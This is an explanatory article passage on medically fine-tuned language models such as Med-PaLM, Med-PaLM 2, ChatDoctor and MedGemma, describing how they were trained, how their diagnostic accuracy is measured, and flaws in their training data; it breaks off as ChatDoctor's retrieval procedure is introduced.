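# Med-PaLM and ChatDoctor: language models fine-tuned on medical knowledge and the evidence on their diagnostic accuracy

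## What a medically tuned language model is and how its accuracy is measured

A medically tuned language model is a general language model that developers have trained further on medical material so that it gives better answers to health questions. Two early examples are Med-PaLM and ChatDoctor. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2022), from a Google team, introduced Med-PaLM in December 2022. *ChatDoctor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023), from a group of university researchers, introduced a much smaller model of that name in March 2023. Both models are now historical, but people still argue over the question they raised of whether medical training makes a model better at diagnosing patients. Researchers have tested this with methods ranging from exam questions to trials with people, and the results do not always agree.

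### From base model to medical model

A language model produces text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its predictions depend on its parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. Developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters to make it better at predicting the next token. PaLM, the Google model that Med-PaLM is based on, learned from 780 billion tokens of web pages, books, Wikipedia articles, news, source code and social media conversations. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues describe this training data in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, the *Nature* version of the Med-PaLM paper (July 2023), and think it likely that a significant part of it was medical. A general model, meaning one with no training stage aimed at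 medicine, can therefore already answer many medical questions.

Developers build a medical language model from an existing one, called the base model. They usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. One example might be a patient's question paired with a doctor's reply, and training adjusts the model's parameters so that similar replies become more likely.

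Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on many different tasks, each written as an instruction with a good response. Without it, a pretrained model only continues text, so it may well follow a question with another question. Google made Flan-PaLM by instruction tuning PaLM, and Flan-PaLM beat PaLM by 9.4% on average across a broad set of tests, most of them not medical. Some writers use the term more loosely. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, a survey by Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), uses it as another name for fine-tuning on worked examples in general.

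Continued pretraining still trains a model to predict the next token, but on specialized text such as medical journals or hospital records. The developers of EHR-R1, one model in the survey, used 3.5 million patient records that follow people over time. However, *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) cites work in which additional pretraining left a model worse at predicting text from the field it was meant to learn. Neither Med-PaLM nor ChatDoctor went through this stage.

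### Why developers wanted medical training

The two teams saw different problems with general models. Li and colleagues thought the models often gave wrong medical answers because they lacked knowledge, having never been trained to capture medicine "specifically or in detail". The models could also be out of date. For example, ChatGPT did not recognise "Mpox", the new name for monkeypox, or Daybue, a drug that US regulators approved in March 2023. Fine-tuning on older conversations cannot fix outdated knowledge, so Li and colleagues added retrieval to ChatDoctor. With retrieval, the system looks up outside documents and puts them in the model's input before it answers.

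The Google team was less worried about knowledge, since Flan-PaLM already did well on exam questions. But clinicians who read its longer answers to the public's health questions found them clearly worse than other clinicians' answers. Singhal and colleagues concluded that medicine, where errors can injure people, needed a model aligned with medical data. Because fine-tuning a model of that size is very expensive and good medical examples are scarce, they chose a method that learns only a short prefix to the input and leaves the model unchanged.

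If general models lack medical knowledge, a larger one with more pretraining might make up the shortfall without any medical training. There was a hint of this in the *Nature* paper, where the smallest PaLM did little better than chance on US licensing-style questions and the largest did far better. If the problem is instead how a model presents what it has learned, a few dozen good examples might be enough to fix it.

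### The two models

Med-PaLM is a 540-billion-parameter model from Google Research and DeepMind. Google announced a successor, Med-PaLM 2, in March 2023. The company did not release the original model, so outsiders had to rely largely on Google's own figures for it. *Exploring Capabilities of Large Language Models such as ChatGPT in Radiation Oncology* called it one of the most powerful medical models but could not test it because the public had no access. Google's figures need careful reading, because Google Research's *Med-PaLM* page credits the model with an exam score that the Med-PaLM paper reports for the base model, Flan-PaLM.

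Med-PaLM 2 became part of MedLM, a product Google offered to a limited group of customers. The terms in Google Cloud's *MedLM models overview* forbade customers to use it for clinical purposes or to give medical advice, and ruled out direct use by patients, so even the commercial version was not a diagnostic tool. A reply in the Google Cloud forum thread *Using MedLM with google-genai lib* gave 29 September 2025 as the date access would end.

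ChatDoctor has 7 billion parameters; Med-PaLM has about 77 times as many. Researchers at the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center, the University of Illinois, Ohio State University and Hangzhou Dianzi University built it by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA-7B on about 100,000 exchanges between patients and doctors from a consultation website. They posted a preprint on 24 March 2023 and published the paper on 24 June. They released the code, data and weights, so anyone with suitable hardware could run, test or build on the model, but they warned that it was for academic research only.

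### What counts as a correct diagnosis

Doctors use "diagnosis" to mean both the name of a disease and the process of identifying it. The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes that process as a cycle. The clinician gathers information from the patient's history, a physical examination, tests and other specialists, interprets it, and forms a working diagnosis. If the diagnosis does not yet fit, the clinician gathers more information. The aim is to reduce uncertainty enough to choose the right care, and treatment may begin before the diagnosis is certain.

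Early in this cycle the working diagnosis is often a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. Researchers who test language models usually ask for the list in order of likelihood and compute top-k accuracy:

top-k accuracy = (cases with the correct diagnosis among the first k entries) ÷ (all cases)

Top-k accuracy is the percentage of cases in which the correct condition is among the model's first k suggestions. If the correct condition comes first in 50 of 100 cases and is among the first five in 80, top-1 accuracy is 50% and top-5 accuracy is 80%. Accuracy can only rise or stay the same as k grows, so a percentage is hard to interpret without its k.

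Sensitivity and specificity apply to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has a particular disease. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test does not flag. Doctors need both measures, because a chatbot that sent everyone with a headache to hospital would have perfect sensitivity for every dangerous cause of headache but a specificity of zero.

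When a disease is rare, most of a chatbot's alarms can be false even if its sensitivity and specificity are high. If 10 of 1,000 people with headaches have a dangerous disease, a chatbot with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag 9 of those 10, but also 99 of the other 990. Only 9 of the 108 people it flags, or one in twelve, would have the disease.

Triage is the separate task of deciding how urgently someone needs care, and where. A person can get the triage right without a diagnosis, by recognising that a symptom needs a doctor today. Someone who names the right disease may still get the triage wrong, for example by waiting a month to seek care that is needed sooner.

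### One patient, five measurements

An invented case shows how much the choice of test matters. A 72-year-old woman has had a new headache over her right temple for two weeks. Her jaw aches when she chews and stops aching when she rests it, and her scalp hurts when she brushes her hair. Her sight is normal.

Her symptoms fit giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of arteries in the head. SDCEP's *giant cell arteritis* page, written for dentists in Scotland, lists all three symptoms and advises emergency referral on strong suspicion, because the patient is likely to need high-dose steroids without delay. NHS Scotland's *Joint rheumatology/ophthalmology giant cell arteritis (GCA) referral guidelines* state that the disease is most common after 70 and almost unknown before 50. Khan and Khalid (2026) report in *P089 Jaw claudication without headache* that between 8% and 19% of patients suffer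 irreversible damage to their sight. They describe an 82-year-old man with jaw pain but no headache, whose family doctor suspected cancer. He was already losing the sight of both eyes by the time anyone made the right diagnosis.

To test the model with an examination question, an examiner turns the woman's case into a vignette, a short written case with the relevant facts already selected, and offers four answers: migraine, tension headache, sinusitis and giant cell arteritis. The model picks the last and earns one mark. MedQA, a widely used set in the style of the US licensing examination, has 1,273 test questions, so each mark changes the total by less than a tenth of a percentage point. This scoring takes little effort, and anyone can repeat it. But the examiner has already done much of a doctor's work by asking about the jaw and guaranteeing that one of the four answers is right. Singhal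 and colleagues concede that this makes multiple-choice questions inherently easier than drawing information out of a patient. Exam scores also don't measure diagnosis alone, because some questions ask about the best test or treatment.

A similarity score measures how closely a model's reply to a patient matches a doctor's reply to the same message. Li and colleagues calculated it with BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts using numerical vectors from another language model. Suppose a patient describes her symptoms to an online doctor, who replies that this may be giant cell arteritis and that she should go to hospital today. If the model's reply has the same greeting, reassurance and advice to see a doctor, but says "tension headache" instead of "giant cell arteritis", it can still score high because most of the wording matches. A correct reply in a very different style may score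 lower. If the doctor was wrong, the model scores higher by making the same mistake.

A clinician can rate a model's reply by filling in a form. The Med-PaLM form had twelve questions on matters such as scientific consensus, possible harm, faulty reasoning and bias; one was "Does the answer omit any content it shouldn't?" Suppose a patient has jaw pain and a headache on one side, and the model replies that such headaches are usually migraine or tension and that she should see a doctor if the pain persists. The clinician may find nothing false in this and still record a serious omission and a risk of harm, because the reply doesn't address her jaw pain or the danger to her sight. Detecting such omissions is an advantage over a similarity score. However, many of the questions used for the Med-PaLM ratings were general, such as how serious atrial fibrillation is, and didn't describe a patient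 to diagnose.

Because doctors' time is expensive, some researchers now have a second language model grade the answers instead. Ren and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters. They had different models grade the same set of answers, which one model had given to 500 items from HealthBench, a test of health conversations with marking criteria written by clinicians. The score was 0.247 when GPT-4.1 was the judge and 0.420 when the smaller GPT-4.1-mini was.

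**A place on a differential list.** Asked to rank possible causes, the model lists tension headache, migraine, giant cell arteritis, sinusitis and a problem in the neck. The correct diagnosis, giant cell arteritis, is third, so the list fails under top-1 accuracy but succeeds under top-3 or top-5 accuracy. The list might be useful to a doctor, who could order a blood test at once, but the woman herself might stop reading at the first line. The measure also penalizes missing a condition that can blind her no more than missing a stiff neck.

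In the last kind of test, the patient uses the model herself. She types that she has had a headache on one side for two weeks and asks what to take. She doesn't mention her jaw because she sees no connection. The researchers then record which condition she thinks she has and whether she would take painkillers, book an appointment or seek help today. Her answers depend on what she told the model, whether it prompted her for more details, and how she understood the reply. The researchers also need a written standard to mark her choice of action. Primary Care Notebook, a reference site for health professionals, advises immediate referral, with a specialist appointment within three working days, or on the same day if a patient has new trouble with her sight.

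The same model could earn the exam mark and fail this woman completely, because the examiner supplied the jaw pain and she did not.

### When two measures disagree

MedGemma-4B is a medical model that Google made from its small general model Gemma 3. Ren and colleagues tested both on eight sets of medical questions, most of them in the style of examinations. MedGemma-4B had an average accuracy of 51.6%, compared with 44.0% for Gemma 3. The gap was wider on MedQA, one of the eight sets, where MedGemma-4B scored 59.7% and Gemma 3 scored 46.2%.

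They then built a test from the records of 1,000 hospital admissions. One task was to identify the drugs missing from a patient's prescription list, and the other was to select the procedures the patient needed. MedGemma-4B averaged 26.9% on this test, below its base model's 37.1%. Medical training therefore appeared to help in the first comparison but hurt in this one.

Most of the other medical models in the comparison beat their base models on the hospital records too, some by a wide margin. In the hospital test, the models received each patient's diagnoses as part of the input and were scored on their choice of treatment, so the test did not measure diagnosis.

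## How Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2 were trained

Google pretrained PaLM on general text, instruction-tuned it to produce Flan-PaLM, and then made Med-PaLM by training a short string of numbers to go in front of Flan-PaLM's input. Only this last stage was specifically medical, and it used 40 examples. For Med-PaLM 2, Google trained a newer base model on about 193,000 medical questions. Some of the methods behind Med-PaLM 2's results required no training and only changed how the team ran the finished model.

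### PaLM and Flan-PaLM

Google trained PaLM in three sizes, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and made one pass through the training text for each. It used 6,144 of its own AI chips to train the largest. In the instruction tuning that produced Flan-PaLM, some inputs contained worked examples as well as an instruction, and some of the training answers included the reasoning behind them.

Singhal and colleagues tested PaLM on medical questions with and without instruction tuning. On PubMedQA, where the model reads a summary of a research article and answers yes, no or maybe, instruction tuning raised the largest model's accuracy from 55.0% to 79.0%. On MedQA, where the model has to supply the medical knowledge itself, accuracy rose only from 58.9% to 60.3%. This suggests that instruction tuning mostly taught PaLM how to carry out a task and added little to its medical knowledge.

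### Instruction prompt tuning

A better prompt can steer a model without any training. The Google team worked with clinicians to add instructions and sample answers before each new question, typically five samples for the public's health questions. Flan-PaLM's answers still fell short, but fine-tuning the whole model was too expensive.

The team chose prompt tuning, a method between these two. A language model first converts each token of its input into a vector, or list of numbers. In PaLM each vector has 18,432 numbers, and the same token always gets the same vector. Prompt tuning adds vectors to the start of the input that don't stand for any token. Training can therefore give them any values, including ones that no text could produce. Researchers call these vectors a soft prompt, and the written instructions and examples a hard prompt.

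Google trained Med-PaLM's soft prompt as follows:

1. The team placed 100 vectors, filled with random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, at the start of the input.
2. After the vectors came a written prompt with instructions, sample answers or both, and then a training question.
3. Flan-PaLM computed a probability for each token of the answer that a clinician had written to that question.
4. The training algorithm worked backwards through the model to find out how each number in the 100 vectors affected those probabilities. It then adjusted the numbers to make the clinician's answer more likely, and left Flan-PaLM's own weights unchanged.
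5. The team repeated this for 200 steps, with 32 examples in each step.

Singhal and colleagues describe the method in words. In the usual notation, training looks for the soft prompt P that minimizes this quantity:

L(P) = − Σ log p_θ(aₜ | P, h, q, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

Here h is the written prompt, q is the question, aₜ is the token at position t in the clinician's answer, and θ stands for Flan-PaLM's weights. The sum runs over every token of every training answer. A token adds 0.69 to the sum if the model assigns it a probability of 0.5, but only 0.11 if the probability is 0.9. Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes the same kind of sum by changing θ, whereas prompt tuning keeps θ fixed and changes only P.

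With 100 vectors of 18,432 numbers each, the team trained 1,843,200 parameters. As a share of the whole model this is

1,843,200 ÷ 540,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000034, or 0.00034%,

which is about one trained number for every 293,000 that stayed as they were. At two bytes per number, the soft prompt would take up less than 4 megabytes, compared with more than a terabyte for the model. An organization could keep one copy of the model and swap in a different soft prompt for each purpose. Training is not free, however, because the algorithm in step 4 still has to work through the entire model to reach the vectors at the start.

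In earlier work on prompt tuning, the soft prompt usually replaced the written one. Google used both for Med-PaLM and named the combination instruction prompt tuning. The same soft prompt, made up of 100 vectors, goes in front of every medical question. The written prompt comes after it and gives the instructions for the particular question set.

### What 40 examples could teach

The team drew questions at random from three collections of health questions from the public: HealthSearchQA, LiveQA and MedicationQA. Typical questions are whether blood in phlegm is serious and whether second-hand smoke can cause a certain eye disease. Five clinicians from the United States and Britain, with experience in primary care, surgery, internal medicine and pediatrics, wrote answers to serve as examples. They then discarded the questions and answers they thought would set a poor example, generally because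 they couldn't write an ideal answer, which left 40 examples. Training ran for 200 steps with 32 examples per step, so each example was used about 160 times.

Singhal and colleagues tried several training settings for Med-PaLM. The usual way to choose among the resulting versions is to compare the probability each assigns to answers held out of training. The team doubted that this would match human judgment of the answers the model wrote, so they asked a single clinician to rank sample answers and kept the version that ranked best.

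A model can learn what a good reply looks like from forty example answers. Med-PaLM's replies in the paper to questions about ear pain, night sweats and hepatitis A all follow much the same plan. The reply on ear pain begins with common causes such as an infection or earwax, goes on to rare but serious ones, and then lists symptoms that warrant seeing a doctor. Clinicians who rated the answers found that Med-PaLM left out important information far less often than Flan-PaLM (in about 15% of answers, compared with nearly half) but included inappropriate or incorrect content slightly more often (18.7% compared with 16.1%). The team attributes both differences to the soft prompt, which made the answers longer and more detailed, so they left out less but had more room for mistakes.

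The 40 training examples were too few to cover many diseases, so they could teach PaLM very little new medicine. *Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2025) gives the median length of Med-PaLM's answers as about 566 characters. If the training answers were about as long, the whole set would come to fewer than 4,000 words, while PaLM had already learned from 780 billion tokens.

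Clinicians found evidence of correct medical knowledge more often in Med-PaLM's answers than in Flan-PaLM's. Since the two models had the same weights, most of that knowledge must already have been in Flan-PaLM, and the soft prompt made the model more likely to use it. In the invented case of the 72-year-old woman with a headache and an aching jaw, a soft prompt could make the model more likely to warn about serious causes. But the model could name giant cell arteritis only if it had learned about the link with jaw pain during pretraining.

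A side experiment supports this reading. The team trained another soft prompt on multiple-choice questions, with examples from five clinicians. The resulting model scored 67.2% on MedQA, while Flan-PaLM without the soft prompt scored 67.6%. If the training had added useful medical knowledge, the score should have gone up. Google's later papers report this 67.2% as Med-PaLM's exam score, although the Med-PaLM whose written answers clinicians rated had a different soft prompt.

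The 40 examples had two other gaps that matter for diagnosis. Each was a single question with a single answer, so none showed the model how to ask a patient for missing facts and then use the reply. The clinicians also discarded questions with no known answer, which probably removed the examples that would have taught the model to express uncertainty.

### Med-PaLM 2: a new base model and ordinary fine-tuning

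Med-PaLM 2 came less than three months after the first Med-PaLM paper and used PaLM 2 as its base model. According to Singhal and colleagues, PaLM 2 improved on PaLM through a better mix of training text, changes to the training objective, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text for a given computing budget.

For Med-PaLM 2, the team fine-tuned the model itself on the training portions of five question sets, rather than using a soft prompt as it had for Med-PaLM. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023 preprint) lists the number of examples from each set and each set's share of the training.

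| Question set | Type | Examples | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | US licensing-style exam questions | 10,178 | 37.5% |
| MedMCQA | Indian medical entrance exam questions | 182,822 | 37.5% |
| HealthSearchQA | Health questions people search for online | 45 | 17.6% |
| LiveQA | Questions sent to the US National Library of Medicine | 10 | 3.9% |
| MedicationQA | The public's questions about medicines | 9 | 3.5% |

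The team first gave each dataset a share of the training mix proportional to its size. It then increased the weight of datasets with more high-quality examples of varied tasks, and checked the effect on held-out multiple-choice questions.

The last three sets have only 64 examples between them, 0.03% of the total, but they made up 25% of the training. Each of these written answers therefore came up about 100 times as often as a MedQA question and about 1,900 times as often as a MedMCQA question. As with the first Med-PaLM, the model had to learn how to write to the public from a few dozen answers.

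The other three quarters of the training consisted of exam questions, which were a new addition. Many MedQA questions describe a patient and ask for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step, so Med-PaLM 2 was trained on thousands of these case descriptions. MedMCQA questions are often much shorter and test a single fact, such as where in the lung a certain sign of tuberculosis appears. Training on nearly 200,000 questions of both kinds can add medical knowledge, which 40 sample answers cannot do. It also makes a model better at handling the multiple-choice format, and an exam score alone doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from each. PubMedQA was not in the training mixture, which the team thought was the likely reason for the model's weaker result on that test.

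"Med-PaLM 2" normally means the model trained on all five sets, which Google calls the unified model. The team also trained a variant only on multiple-choice questions. The best-known figure for Med-PaLM 2, 86.5% on MedQA, comes from a variant fine-tuned on MedQA alone. The doctors who rated Med-PaLM 2's written answers were rating the unified model, not that variant, and the unified model scored 85.4% on MedQA.

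### Ensemble refinement

Inference means running a trained model to get an answer. Using more computation during inference can often improve the answers without changing the model's weights.

The simplest such method in Google's work is self-consistency. The model answers the same question 11 times, each time with written reasoning, and the most frequent answer becomes the final one. The answers differ because the model picks each token partly at random.

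For Med-PaLM 2, the team developed an extension called ensemble refinement. The model first writes 11 explanations again, each with an answer. It then receives the question together with all 11 explanations and writes a new explanation and answer. It does this second step 33 times, and the most frequent of those answers becomes the final one. The method takes 44 responses per question, or about 56,000 for the 1,273 questions in the MedQA test.

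Suppose the question describes the woman with the headache. Six of the 11 first-stage answers are migraine, four are giant cell arteritis, citing the jaw pain, and one is tension headache. Self-consistency would pick migraine because it counts only the final answers. In the second stage of ensemble refinement, the model also reads the explanations, so the argument about jaw pain may lead it to choose giant cell arteritis. If none of the 11 explanations mentioned the jaw pain, the second stage would have little basis for correcting the answer.

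The method could in principle improve longer written answers too. Because of the cost, the team used it only on multiple-choice questions.

### Chain of retrieval

The 2025 paper on Med-PaLM 2 added a second method, chain of retrieval, for harder questions. Specialists at Stanford had sent these questions to a consultation service while treating patients in 2017 and 2018, and the team used 20 of them. Even specialists often have to look things up to answer such questions. The method has six steps:

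1. Med-PaLM 2 writes a first answer, without any sample answers in its prompt.
2. It splits this answer into separate claims that need checking.
3. It writes search queries for the claims.
4. The system runs the queries through Google Search and collects relevant studies and websites.
5. The model summarizes each document separately.
6. Med-PaLM 2 writes the final answer from the question and the summaries.

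The prompt for the last step leaves out the first answer. Singhal and colleagues found this important because the model otherwise tended to stick to that answer, even though it had written it without sources. For example, if the first answer wrongly recommended a drug, the model might repeat the recommendation even when a summary contradicted it. Without the first answer, the model has to rely on the summaries and its own training.

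Many retrieval systems look up the user's question in a fixed collection of documents. Chain of retrieval searches the web for evidence on the claims in a draft answer, so its searches are more specific, but they depend on what the draft covers. If the first answer to the woman's question discusses only migraine and tension headache, the queries will be about those two conditions and may never turn up a page on giant cell arteritis.

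### Which gains came from training

Self-consistency and ensemble refinement account for a good part of the exam results. Flan-PaLM scored 60.3% on MedQA with a single answer per question and 67.6% with self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over several sampled answers, so more than seven points of its best-known score came from inference rather than training. Having the model write out its reasoning once, without the vote, did not improve accuracy. On PubMedQA, the vote lowered Flan-PaLM's accuracy from 79.0% to 75.2%.

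The unified Med-PaLM 2 model first scored 75.0% on PubMedQA. After the team tried other prompts on a separate set of questions, the model reached 79.8% with one answer per question and 81.8% with a vote over 11 answers, without any change to its weights.

Med-PaLM 2 scored more than 19 points higher than Med-PaLM on MedQA, but the base model, medical training and inference method had all changed. The paper's main comparison includes Flan-PaLM and GPT-4 but not PaLM 2 without medical training, so it doesn't show how much of the gain the new base model alone would have produced.

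The team used chain of retrieval only at inference and didn't train the model on any of its six steps. Singhal and colleagues also consider the method suitable for other language models. A good result with it is therefore evidence for the whole system, including the search engine, and weaker evidence about the value of medical fine-tuning.

### What became of Google's medical models

Google's extensions of the Med-PaLM line included Med-PaLM M, a research version that could also handle images and other data, and MedLM, a commercial service. Google Research lists skin photographs, retinal images, X-rays, tissue slides, health records and genetic data among Med-PaLM M's inputs. LLM Reference's directory entry *MedLM Models by Google DeepMind* dates MedLM's release to 2023 and lists a medium and a large version.

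MedLM lasted about two years. Access was due to end in September 2025, but in August 2026 Google Research's page on Med-PaLM still described MedLM as available.

In 2024 Google presented Med-Gemini, a family of medical research models fine-tuned from Gemini, the general model that succeeded PaLM 2. Google also developed AMIE, a research system for conversations with patients.

The models now open to outside developers are a separate family, MedGemma, which Google builds from its small Gemma models. Anyone who accepts Google's terms can download the weights. Dennstädt, in *AI Models for Medicine*, dates the first release to May 2025, and Golden and Pilgrim (2025) announced further versions that July in *MedGemma*. The first generation came in sizes of 4 billion and 27 billion parameters. All versions except one text-only model accept both images and text. According to Google's *MedGemma 1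 model card*, the company separately pretrained the part that processes images on medical pictures such as chest X-rays and photographs of skin.

MedGemma 1.5, a 4-billion-parameter model, followed on 13 January 2026. According to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), it can now work with three-dimensional CT and MRI scans and whole slides of tissue, compare chest X-rays taken at different times, and locate structures in an image. It also handles laboratory reports and health records better than its predecessor.

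Google's aim changed between Med-PaLM and MedGemma. Med-PaLM was a finished system for answering medical questions, and few people outside the company could use it. *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5* (Golden and Mahvar, 2026) describes the MedGemma models as starting points that developers should test and adapt. Outsiders can therefore check Google's figures and compare each model with its base model. But a hospital that uses a product built on MedGemma can't rely on those figures, because the product's developer may have changed the model a great deal.

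The latest version, MedGemma 2, is built on Gemma 4 and was announced on 3 December 2026 in *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026). *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet* (Faisal, 2026) describes two sizes. The larger is meant for hospital servers. It has 25.2 billion parameters and uses 3.8 billion of them for each token. The smaller can run on a laptop or phone. According to *MedGemma 2* (Redacción Médica, 2026), it scores 82.3% on MedQA, well above the 67.6% that Flan-PaLM reached four years earlier with 540 billion parameters.

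MedGemma 2 can also use outside tools. In chain of retrieval, Med-PaLM 2 went through the same steps for every question, in an order Google's engineers had set. MedGemma 2 can detect when information is missing and request it. For example, it can write a database query for a patient's earlier records, or code that calculates a clinical risk score, and then continue with the result. On MedAgentBench, which tests this kind of tool use in medicine, the larger MedGemma 2 model scored 86.3%, compared with 81.3% for the Gemma 4 model of the same size.

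Google states that clinicians must oversee and verify any clinical tool built on the model. Google has published no accuracy scores for the compressed version that runs offline on a phone, so developers who want to use it will have to test it themselves.

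## How ChatDoctor and the open medical models were trained

Li and colleagues trained ChatDoctor by changing the weights of a small model, using about 100,000 replies that doctors had typed on a consultation website, whereas Med-PaLM's training adjusted only a short prefix, using 40 answers. They also had ChatDoctor look things up before it answered, and some of its best-known answers depended on that step. In the same period, developers of other open models, whose weights anyone can download, trained them mainly on examination questions, flashcards and research papers.

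### Two training stages

The base model was LLaMA-7B, which Meta had pretrained on one trillion tokens of public text. Li and colleagues could not train ChatGPT because its weights were not public. LLaMA-7B was small enough for them to train, and it performed about as well as the much larger GPT-3 on several general tests.

To give the model basic conversation skills, the team first tuned LLaMA on 52,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a Stanford project whose researchers had used an OpenAI model to write both the tasks and the responses. The team then trained the model on the exchanges from the website HealthCareMagic.

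Each HealthCareMagic item has an instruction to answer as a doctor, a patient's message and a doctor's reply. Li and colleagues followed Alpaca's training method and give no formula. Training of this kind normally minimizes

L(θ) = − Σ log p_θ(rₜ | i, m, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

This is the same kind of sum as Med-PaLM's, where i is the instruction, m is the patient's message and rₜ is the t-th token of the doctor's reply. Unlike Med-PaLM's training, this training adjusts θ, the model's own 7 billion weights. The sum covers only the reply's tokens, so the model learns to generate the reply from the patient's message but not to generate the message itself.

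The training loss weights every token equally, regardless of its medical importance. In a doctor's 100-token reply, three tokens might name the disease, while the other 97 make up a greeting, reassurance, a suggested test and a goodbye. A model can therefore lower its loss a good deal by learning how online doctors write, even if it does not get better at choosing the disease.

The team used batches of 192 items, which means that the training algorithm updated the weights once for every 192 exchanges. It went through the data three times (three epochs), so the number of updates was about

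100,000 × 3 ÷ 192 ≈ 1,560.

The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, rose to 2 × 10⁻⁵ over the first 3% of updates, or about 47 updates. Each item was limited to 512 tokens. Training took three hours on six A100 processors, or 18 processor-hours, with each update taking about seven seconds.

*Dataset Card for "ChatDoctor-HealthCareMagic-100k"*, which describes a public copy of the data, lists 112,165 items, slightly more than the round figure of 100,000. Three passes through them would take about 1,750 updates. The copy holds about 126 million characters, or roughly 30 million tokens, and LLaMA's pretraining text was more than 30,000 times as large. The second stage could add far more medical knowledge than Med-PaLM's 40 answers could, but most of ChatDoctor's knowledge of disease probably still came from pretraining.

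Anyone rebuilding ChatDoctor should check the training settings, because a sample command published online differs from the paper. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of scientific software, reproduces the command in instructions from a copy of the ChatDoctor code. It makes one pass through the data in batches of 128, with a learning rate a tenth of the one in the paper. That comes to fewer than 900 updates, each much smaller than those in the paper, so the resulting model would probably be closer to the original LLaMA than the published ChatDoctor was.

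### What the conversations contain

The Alpaca team had used a language model to write its instructions. Li and colleagues decided against generating their conversations this way because real patients describe symptoms casually and vaguely, and the researchers expected invented patients to be too specific and too much alike.

To clean the real conversations, the ChatDoctor team used a program to remove exchanges that were too short, most of which contained no useful answer. They also removed replies with errors by hand, erased details that could identify the doctor or patient, and ran the text through a grammar checker, LanguageTool. They do not report how many replies they rejected for errors, who judged them or by what standard. Reading all 100,000 replies at one minute each would take a person more than 1,600 hours, so a thorough medical check of every reply seems unlikely.

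Some of the cleaning damaged the text. In the released data, one doctor tells a patient with a stomach infection to avoid "carbonated sweetened soft Chat Doctor". The missing word is almost certainly "drinks". A rule for removing doctors' names seems to have matched the letters "dr" at the start of any word, deleted what followed and inserted the model's name. The same fault would remove the treatment terms "drug" and "drainage". The swelling remedy Chymoral Forte appears as "Choral forte", probably because the grammar checker did not recognize the name. The cleaning also failed to remove all personal details, since at least one message still opens with the patient's first name.

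The medical quality of the replies is a more serious problem. One patient in the data, who had suffered a brain bleed from an aneurysm the year before, now had severe pain in both temples, unlike earlier headaches, and numbness that came and went in the left arm. Symptoms like these would normally call for urgent assessment. Without having examined the patient or seen a scan, the doctor replied that the cause might be a chronic tension headache and suggested medicine for anxiety.

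During training, the doctor's reply is used as the correct answer. The released items have no field for a confirmed diagnosis, a test result or what happened to the patient later, so the training algorithm can't distinguish good opinions from bad ones and makes the model more likely to produce both.

One bad reply among 100,000 has little effect. The model learns what doctors on the site typically write in response to each kind of message, and if most of their replies are sensible, the typical reply may be better than many individual ones. This works best for common conditions, such as a headache caused by migraine or sinusitis, which the typical reply would name. The 72-year-old woman with giant cell arteritis needs an unusual reply, and the model is unlikely to learn to write one unless the data includes similar patients whose doctors recognised the disease.

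ChatDoctor also learned the site's style of reply. The project's instructions include the model's reply to a patient who had a one-sided headache with a heavy cold and feared a brain tumour. The reply opens with thanks for the query and states that there is no need to worry about a tumour. It then gives sinusitis as the most likely cause, suggests an X-ray and decongestants, and ends with best wishes. It sounds certain that there is no tumour, although nobody has examined the patient.

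In *HuatuoGPT, Towards Taming Language Models To Be a Doctor*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a Chinese medical model on both doctors' and ChatGPT's replies, because they saw drawbacks in relying on doctors' replies alone. ChatGPT's replies tend to be more patient, more detailed and better organised, which makes them more pleasant to read, but ChatGPT has not examined the patient either.

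It is also unclear whether the team had permission to use the conversations. *Dataset Card for MedDialog*, which describes another collection from the same website, quotes HealthCareMagic's 2012 terms, which forbid scraping (automated copying) "for commercial or any other purpose whatsoever". Li and colleagues mention no agreement with the site.

Other developers have still reused the data. Sun (2024), in *LlamaCare*, tuned a later 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the HealthCareMagic conversations, along with 5,000 generated by ChatGPT and about 10,000 from iCliniq, a second consultation site. Li and colleagues had kept the iCliniq conversations out of ChatDoctor's training so that they could test it on them. The same test would not be a fair measure of a model trained on those conversations.

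### One message and one reply

Each "conversation" in the released data has a single input and a single output. It ends with the doctor's first reply, so there are no later turns in which the patient answers the doctor's questions.

The site's format seems to be the reason. *MedDialog*, by He, Chen and colleagues, describes a collection of 257,454 English consultations from HealthCareMagic and iCliniq, dating from 2008 to 2020. It reports 257,454 messages from patients and the same number from doctors, an average of one from each per consultation.

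A doctor in this position can ask questions but must give advice without waiting for the answers. In the sample consultation that He and colleagues print, a 39-year-old woman reports mild chest pain, anaemia and a low level of vitamin B12. The doctor asks whether she has acid reflux or heartburn, then, in the same message, recommends a muscle relaxant, vitamin tablets, iron-rich food and weight loss. The doctor covers several possible causes because there may not be another chance to narrow them down.

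A model trained on such replies can learn to include a question, because some doctors do, but not to end its reply there or to revise its assessment once the patient answers. The training covers the part of the diagnostic cycle where a doctor forms an opinion but leaves out gathering more information, so it would not teach ChatDoctor to ask the woman with the headache about her jaw.

The Alpaca stage does not add multi-turn dialogue either, since each item pairs one instruction with one response. Med-PaLM's 40 examples had the same limitation, but one might have expected a larger collection of real consultations to avoid it.

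### How ChatDoctor looks things up

Li and colleagues gave ChatDoctor two outside sources, Wikipedia and a table of diseases that they compiled from MedlinePlus, the US National Library of Medicine's health site for the public. The table lists symptoms, tests, treatments and medicines for more than 700 diseases, and the team could update it without retraining the model.

The procedure runs as follows:

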